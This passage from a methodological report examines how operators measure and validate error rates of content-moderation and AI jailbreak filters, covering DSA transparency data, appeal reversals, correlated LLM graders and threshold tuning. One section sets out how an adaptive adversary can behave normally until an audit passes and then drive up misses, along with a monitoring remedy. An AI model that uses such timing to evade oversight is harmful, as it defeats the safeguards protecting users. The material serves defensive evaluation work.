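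Averages over a quarter or half-year can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025. If the bug lasted three days, it would have added only about 3 percent to the quarter's total.

A change in labelling can change the figures even if the filter stays the same. In the same update, Meta attributed an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent of views, to new reviewer training and review workflows. Measured recall would likewise fall from 0.73 to 0.49 if better-trained reviewers recognised 50 percent more violations, all of them in posts that the filter had allowed.

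### Two counts of the same removals

Outsiders can check these reports against a public database, to which the Act also requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each restriction. The reports and the database have used matching categories since July 2025, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents as a way to find mismatches at scale.

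Trujillo and colleagues compared how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms of service.

| Platform | Actions in the report | Actions in the database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
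| X | 20.87 million | none |

Facebook's counts in its report and in the database differ by about 7 percent, but YouTube reported 176 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, while the database has 1,755,538. X submits statements only for illegal content.

The platforms' reports and the database also differ on which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its entries as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X recorded the decisions on the day users posted the content.

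To verify a platform's precision, an auditor would first draw a random sample of its automated removals. The database cannot supply one if most removals are missing or the automation field is wrong. It also contains no content, so the auditor could not relabel even a valid sample. Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report. The report's score reflects how well X completed the template, because they could not test whether the near-perfect precision and recall X reported were correct.

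### Why an appeal reversal rate is not an FPR

The most widely quoted evidence of wrongful removals comes from appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or 30 percent. This rate covers only appealed decisions, so it does not measure the share of all removals that are mistakes or the share of harmless posts that platforms wrongly remove.

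An FPR divides wrongful blocks by all harmless items, including the great majority that nobody blocked. A reversal rate divides successful appeals by all appeals, so it depends on who decides to appeal. The invented filter has 9,950 wrongful blocks and 4,750 correct ones, for an FPR of 1 percent. Assume that the operator gets every appeal right:

| Wrongly blocked users who appeal | Rightly blocked users who appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
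|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2% | 1,090 | 995 | 91% |
| 2% | 10% | 674 | 199 | 30% |

The filter makes the same decisions in both rows. An operator could also lower its reversal rate without changing the filter, by making the appeal form so tedious that only persistent offenders complete it.

Reversal counts also leave out wrongful removals that the platform's second reviewer mistakenly upholds. Appeals can concern decisions by human moderators as well as automated ones. The template's complaint figures include complaints that a platform left a reported post up, and a reversal in such a case corrects a missed violation rather than a wrongful removal.

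The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts a 2019 warning from experts whom Facebook had commissioned to assess its transparency reports. The experts wanted appeal reversal rates to be public, but wrote that "they should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", and also asked for precision and recall.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which checks whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. Its *Transparency Report* covers the year to March 2026.

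| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---:|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88 percent. The centre reports default decisions separately, which is right for an error rate because nobody judged the content. But leaving them out means platforms could lower the rate by withholding the cases they expect to lose. Bank supervisors avoid that problem by counting a day without data as an exception.

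Among reviewed cases, the centre disagreed with 52 percent of removals and 63 percent of decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave content up. The 63 percent figure resembles a false omission rate (the share of allowed items that are harmful), but it covers only posts that users disputed because they looked harmful. It isn't an FNR, whose denominator would be all harmful posts, including those the platform removed. The results are good evidence that platforms often get disputed cases wrong, and a reviewer could learn from those cases which kinds of post the filter misses, but not how often it misses them.

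### What AI developers publish

AI developers don't report their figures in a common format, and several figures that look like error rates measure something else. The figures below appeared earlier in this report, but comparing them shows which combination is missing.

| Published figure | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first jailbreak filter: 1.50% and 26.05% | FPR | Harmless chemistry questions from two standard tests |
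| Cunningham and colleagues, newer jailbreak filter: 0.05% | Flag rate | A month of live queries |
| Anthropic, biology filter: about 85% fewer fallbacks | Change in the number of blocks | The company's own testing |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment: 78% at a 1% FPR | Agreement with a stronger classifier on flagged conversations | Claude Fable 5's conversations |
| Pal and colleagues, Uber's filter: 4.7% and 3.6% | FNR and FPR | Test messages, 43% of which the filter should block |

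The flag rate of 0.05 percent is the figure most likely to be mistaken for an FPR, but it only sets an upper limit on one. Combined with an estimate of prevalence, it also gives a lower limit on the FNR. If 0.5 percent of the queries had been harmful, as in the invented traffic, a filter that flagged 0.05 percent of them would have missed at least 90 percent of the harmful ones, even if every flag was correct. The filter could have an FNR of 5 percent or less at that flag rate only if at most about one query in 1,900 was harmful. Prevalence may well be that low for the narrow set of dangers that a jailbreak filter covers, but the flag rate alone isn't enough to confirm it.

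Only Uber's figures in the table include an FNR against reference labels, and they come from a test set. None of the figures compares an FNR measured on live traffic with a target set in advance. The European platform reports don't either, because they give recall without a target.

The amount of review required is a likely reason. If all the flags in Cunningham and colleagues' month of traffic were correct and the filter's FNR was 5 percent, only about one unflagged query in 38,000 would be a miss. Reviewers would have to read about 114,000 randomly chosen unflagged queries and find nothing harmful before the developer could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that misses were no more common than that. At a minute per query, this would take one person about a year, and if even one query turned out to be harmful, the sample would no longer support the claim.

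## Why a matching error rate is not validation

Suppose the operator has labelled so much of March's traffic that chance hardly affects the measured FNR, which is 5.0 percent, exactly on target. The filter may still not be validated, because validation requires evidence that it meets its target under the conditions in which it will operate, and that evidence must come from data that was not used to set the filter.

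Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, examine inferences of this kind from the test scores of machine-learning models. They borrow from educational testing the view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and they write the inference as

measurement and assumptions → conclusion

Even concluding that the filter would do about as well on more requests of the same kind requires assumptions, usually that the test data are independent of the filter, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Conclusions about other traffic or later months need further assumptions, and the operator's announcement includes none. Earlier sections covered random labelling errors, low power, repeated looks and exchangeability. A larger sample would do little to fix most of the problems below.

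### Graders that share the filter's blind spots

A filter and the model that grades it may have been trained on similar text, so they may miss the same harmful requests. Suppose the filter catches 4,750 of 5,000 harmful requests, a true FNR of 5 percent. If the grader labels all 4,750 as harmful but only 20 percent of the 250 the filter missed, it counts 50 misses, and the measured FNR is 1 percent. If the measured FNR is exactly 5 percent with the same 4,750 caught, the filter has missed 1,250 of 6,000 harmful requests, a true FNR of 21 percent.

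*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang et al., 2015) illustrates the same effect with assumed numbers. Doctors usually check new typhoid tests against blood culture, which finds only about half of all cases. In the example, a new test detects 80 of 100 infected patients, and culture detects 50. If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 cases that culture finds, which matches its true detection rate of 80 percent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it detects 48 of the 50. Its measured false negative rate is then 4 percent, although its true rate is 20 percent.

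Language models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs in one dataset, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

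n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.56, so three models from three companies carried the evidence of 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. None of this work used moderation logs, so the 80 percent above remains an invented figure, but it shows that agreement among several graders is weak protection.

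Human reviewers can have the same gap if the automation decides what they see. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators checked a random set of posts and found ten with the kinds of harm that the social network Bluesky labels automatically. Bluesky had labelled six of them. Ten posts are too few for a useful estimate of the share it labels (the 95 percent interval runs from 26 to 88 percent). Labels can be missing because moderators there usually review only content that someone has reported or a system has surfaced, so a post that nobody notices may never reach them.

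The best reply is to measure how much the grader's errors overlap with the filter's. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) advise checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers. They found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. An operator can also pick a grader unlike the filter. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, although the small models were much less accurate.

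Statistical corrections alone won't fix the measured error rate. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several standard corrections in simulations where the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. All of them performed poorly, as expected, because they assume no such correlation.

### Tuning the threshold on the log

In the simpler audit of 400 harmful requests, the filter missed 28. The operator could lower the threshold until only 20 of those 400 score below it and recompute the FNR on the same log. The result would be 5.0 percent, even for a filter that scored requests at random, because the operator chose the threshold to produce it.

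One such adjustment does little harm if the traffic stays the same. The new threshold's true FNR averages 21/401, or 5.2 percent, by the ranking argument used for calibration. Trying many versions does more harm. Suppose the operator tests 20 rewordings of the filter's prompt on the same 400 requests, and each has a true FNR of 7 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one misses 20 or fewer is about 75 percent, and the operator will keep that one.

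A correction for 20 tests would handle this case if the operator had listed the rewordings in advance. In practice, people look at the misses, revise the prompt and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why simple corrections fail here. Each new version depends on earlier results from the same data, so nobody can list all the tests beforehand. The paper's remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the reserved data. If a version does about as well on the reserved data as on the tuning data, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the reserved-data result with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the reserved data that the analyst can check many versions, provided not too many fail this comparison.

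Ordinary benchmark reuse has done less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which are rare enough to leak little information.

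Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when there are many ways to be best. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. An attacker that saw the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one beat on all tasks ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95 percent of trials. The figure was 49 percent when the attacker saw only new records of one overall score. They leave open whether this happens in normal development. An operator that tunes for ten languages and several kinds of harm also has many criteria but makes far fewer attempts, so I expect the damage to be modest.

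### Groups and severities behind one rate

The 250 misses may be very unevenly spread.

| Harmful requests | Number | Missed | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4,500 | 175 | 3.9% |
| Other languages | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| All | 5,000 | 250 | 5.0% |

The operator has kept its promise, which covered only the overall miss rate, but that rate depends on the mix of languages among harmful requests. If harmful requests in other languages triple to 1,500 and nothing else changes, the filter misses 400 of 6,000, or 6.7 percent, which would breach the promise. Nobody could have seen this risk from the March figure alone.

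Breaking the results down by group would usually reveal a gap this large, but the operator has to specify the group beforehand. An audit of 400 harmful requests would contain about 40 in other languages. In a test of that group at the 5 percent significance level, five or more misses would indicate a breach, which would happen about 74 percent of the time if the true FNR were 15 percent.

Severity can vary in the same way. Suppose 500 of each month's harmful requests are severe, such as requests for help with a weapon, and the other 4,500 are mild.

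| Month | Severe requests missed | Mild requests missed | Overall FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 10 of 500 (2%) | 240 of 4,500 (5.3%) | 5.0% |
| April | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 4,500 (3.3%) | 5.0% |

April is far worse, even though the overall FNR is the same. The operator could weight each miss by its severity, but people will disagree about the weights. A separate, stricter target for severe requests is easier to defend but hard to check. As with the confidence guarantee, checking a 1 percent limit would require at least 299 severe requests. If one request in 2,000 is severe, the operator would have to label about 600,000 randomly sampled requests to find that many.

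A low rate of one kind of error can also distract from a high rate of the other. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four models built for moderation, and all of them raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. But two of the four missed many of the harmful items: Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent.

### New rules for the same decisions

A policy change can bring a filter's error rate down to its target without changing any of the filter's decisions. Suppose the target is 5 percent, and under policy 7 the filter missed 400 of 5,150 harmful requests, or 7.8 percent. Those requests included 150 first-person accounts of self-harm, all of which the filter missed. Policy 8 stops treating such accounts as harmful, so the same decisions now count as 250 misses in 5,000 harmful requests, which is exactly 5 percent.

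The new policy may well be the better one. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines a filter's apparent misses on several public test sets. In one set, the misses were personal accounts of injuries or past self-harm. One questionable miss was a cyclist's description of a fall. Whether such stories are unsafe depends on the policy, so counting them as errors may overstate the false negative rate.

An operator can change its rules and keep its statistics comparable by labelling one sample under both policies and publishing both error rates. The sample must include requests that reviewers once called harmless, because some requests that were correctly passed under the old policy count as misses under a stricter one. The operator also has to relabel the 199 calibration examples, since the original guarantee applied to harm as policy 7 defined it.

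### Blocking changes what users send

The operator calibrated the filter on requests from people who had not yet encountered it. Once the filter starts blocking requests, some of these people change what they send. Suppose users reword and resend 1,000 of the 4,750 blocked harmful requests, and the filter misses 200 of these. The month's total is then 6,000 harmful requests with 450 misses, an FNR of 7.5 percent.

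Users may also stop sending requests that the filter would catch. If half of those requests never arrive, 2,375 catches and 250 misses remain, and the FNR rises to 9.5 percent. The rate now exceeds its target because the filter discouraged people it was able to stop, even though nobody obtained anything harmful that they would not have obtained before.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change their own data in this way, where D(θ) denotes the data that arise when model θ is in use. An operator that replays March's log at a new threshold θ′ learns how θ′ performs on D(θ), the traffic produced under the old threshold, but needs to know how it performs on D(θ′). A month in shadow mode has the same limitation, because users never encounter a block.

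Resetting the threshold every month may eventually close that gap. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond only mildly to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped). A count of misses is not smooth, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a filter's threshold. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds that retraining can stabilise even when the model strongly influences the data, as long as part of what the model predicts is unaffected by it.

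When forecasts influence outcomes, repeatedly adjusting them to match the results can settle on a forecast that is accurate but not the best available. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecaster who keeps adjusting to the results ends up at 75 percent, where forecast and outcome agree. A forecast of 83 percent would be off by more than six points, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. Similarly, a filter's realised error rate could match its target every month even though a different threshold would have led to fewer misses.

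### Adversaries who outlast the audit

Most users who reword a blocked request are reacting to the filter, but a determined adversary may also react to the audit. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, an October preprint, proves a limit on what any finite test can guarantee. The proof concerns robots and AI agents, but its argument also applies to the audit if each trial is a harmful request and each failure is a miss.

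The result needs four assumptions. The adversary can tell when the system has passed, the pass is final, nobody inspects what happens afterwards, and until then everything the auditor observes has the same distribution as it would without an adversary. Let p be the normal failure rate, v the higher rate that the adversary can cause, H the number of uninspected trials after the pass, and 1 − γ the chance that the audit passes an unattacked system. The expected number of extra failures can then reach at least

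H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

If p is 5 percent, v is 50 percent, and the audit passes a good filter 95 percent of the time, the adversary can cause an average of about 2,140 extra misses over the next 5,000 harmful requests. The audit goes exactly as it would without an adversary, so it passes just as often, and each harmful request after a pass adds an average of v − p misses. The formula does not include the auditor's sample size or significance level, so a stricter test helps only if it also fails more good filters.

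These assumptions are demanding, since real adversaries rarely control all harmful traffic and an operator that audits every month is still inspecting. Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring and make the pass revocable. The monitor is a version of the betting test that spreads its starting capital over many possible failure rates and permanently shuts the system down when the capital reaches 1/α. For the same 5,000 requests, with a normal rate of 5 percent and α at 5 percent, the excess over that rate is at most about 203 misses, whatever the adversary does and even if it can see the capital.

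That bound assumes that someone observes the true outcome of every trial before the next one begins. The hypothetical operator labels only a small sample and waits weeks for the results, so it cannot claim a figure close to 203. It could get closer by obtaining labels faster or by suspending the filter's approval whenever an alarm sounds.

### What a match is still worth

The comparison is still useful because it can show that a promised error rate was not met. Some of the problems above strengthen that evidence. For example, a grader that overlooks misses lowers the measured FNR, so if the measured rate is above target anyway, the true rate is probably even higher.

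The comparison also exposes faults that nobody was looking for, such as the 10,000 requests that passed without a score.

Repeated matches are also stronger evidence than a single match. If months were exchangeable, the chance that the thirteenth had a higher FNR than each of the previous twelve would be at most 1 in 13. Months are not exchangeable when adversaries learn or the product changes, but twelve months that include a news event, a new feature and a model update are better evidence than twelve quiet ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat their conditions as matters of degree, and accept that weaker versions can be enough for some conclusions. An operator can reasonably claim "no breach in twelve varied months", but "validated" claims more than that record supports.

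### What would count as validation

Medical researchers use a checklist called QUADAS-2 to judge studies of diagnostic tests. They check, among other things, whether the investigators fixed the threshold in advance, whether the people reading the test and the reference standard were unaware of each other's results, and whether every patient received the same reference standard and stayed in the analysis. Storey and colleagues applied the checklist to 409 comparisons of typhoid tests and rated 286 as having a high risk of bias, so a well-known checklist does not guarantee good studies. The operator can still use it to identify what to settle before April's requests arrive.

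The plan should specify the filter version, threshold, policy, groups, sample size and pass mark, and how the analysts will treat missing records and disputed labels. Nobody should use April's labels for tuning until the operator has reported the result. The operator can then add them to the tuning data and keep May's requests as the untouched set.

Hiding the filter's verdict from the reviewer is not enough to make the labels valid. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, on dental X-rays, separates three properties that people tend to confuse. A reference is independent if the people who set it had no access to the data under test. It is accurate if it is close to the truth, and even an independent three-dimensional scan finds only about nine in ten cases of this disease of the tooth root. It has construct validity if it measures what the claim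 is about. Experts' marks on the same X-rays that the model read are adequate for testing whether the model finds what experts see on X-rays, but not whether it finds the disease. Likewise, a reviewer who reads the same request as the filter can support the claim that the filter applies the policy, but judging whether the answer would have helped someone do harm may need a specialist.

#### Planted test items

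An operator can plant harmful requests instead of searching for rare ones in ordinary traffic. It writes or collects requests that it already knows to be harmful or harmless, sends them through the same gateway as ordinary traffic, and discards the chatbot's replies. Of 1,000 planted harmful requests, a filter with an FNR of 5 percent would miss about 50, which gives a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 6.5 percent for the FNR. To find 1,000 harmful requests by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 requests.

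Planted items can also test the grader. Suppose the operator adds to the grader's queue 200 harmful requests that the filter is known to miss, and the grader recognises only 40. At that rate, the 50 apparent misses it found in live traffic suggest about 250 real ones. Allowing for sampling error in the 200 items, the range is about 190 to 340, which puts the corrected FNR between 3.9 and 6.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

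Both calculations assume that the planted items resemble the real ones, which is the weak point of the method. The set will lack any kind of harm that nobody at the company has noticed. Items from outside experts, user reports and other companies' incidents reduce this problem but don't remove it. Planted requests can also look artificial or come from new accounts with no history, and a filter that uses such signals may treat them differently. Developers who see the items will eventually tune the filter to them, so the operator has to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The operator must also exclude them from the traffic counts, because 1,000 extra harmful requests would raise the apparent prevalence by a fifth.

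They are most useful for severe harm and small groups, where random sampling finds almost nothing. They cannot replace the random sample, because it is the only source of items that nobody selected by hand.

#### Scope and expiry

Freiesleben and Zezulka's last step is to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The operator of the invented filter might be able to defend the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that version 4.1 at a threshold of 0.62 missed less than 5 percent of the harmful English text requests in the consumer app in April, as policy 7 defines harm. The operator would list other languages and images as untested. *Safety-Flag* supports being this specific, because its results suggest that moderation models can miss more harmful content when it lies outside their documented coverage.

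The claim should lapse when the operator changes the model, prompt, threshold or policy, or when the filter fails an audit triggered by an alarm. It also needs an end date, because users and adversaries change their behaviour without notice. Singh's formula offers some guidance on setting that date, because the possible damage grows in proportion to the number of uninspected requests. At constant traffic, a three-month claim allows a quarter of the extra misses that a one-year claim would.
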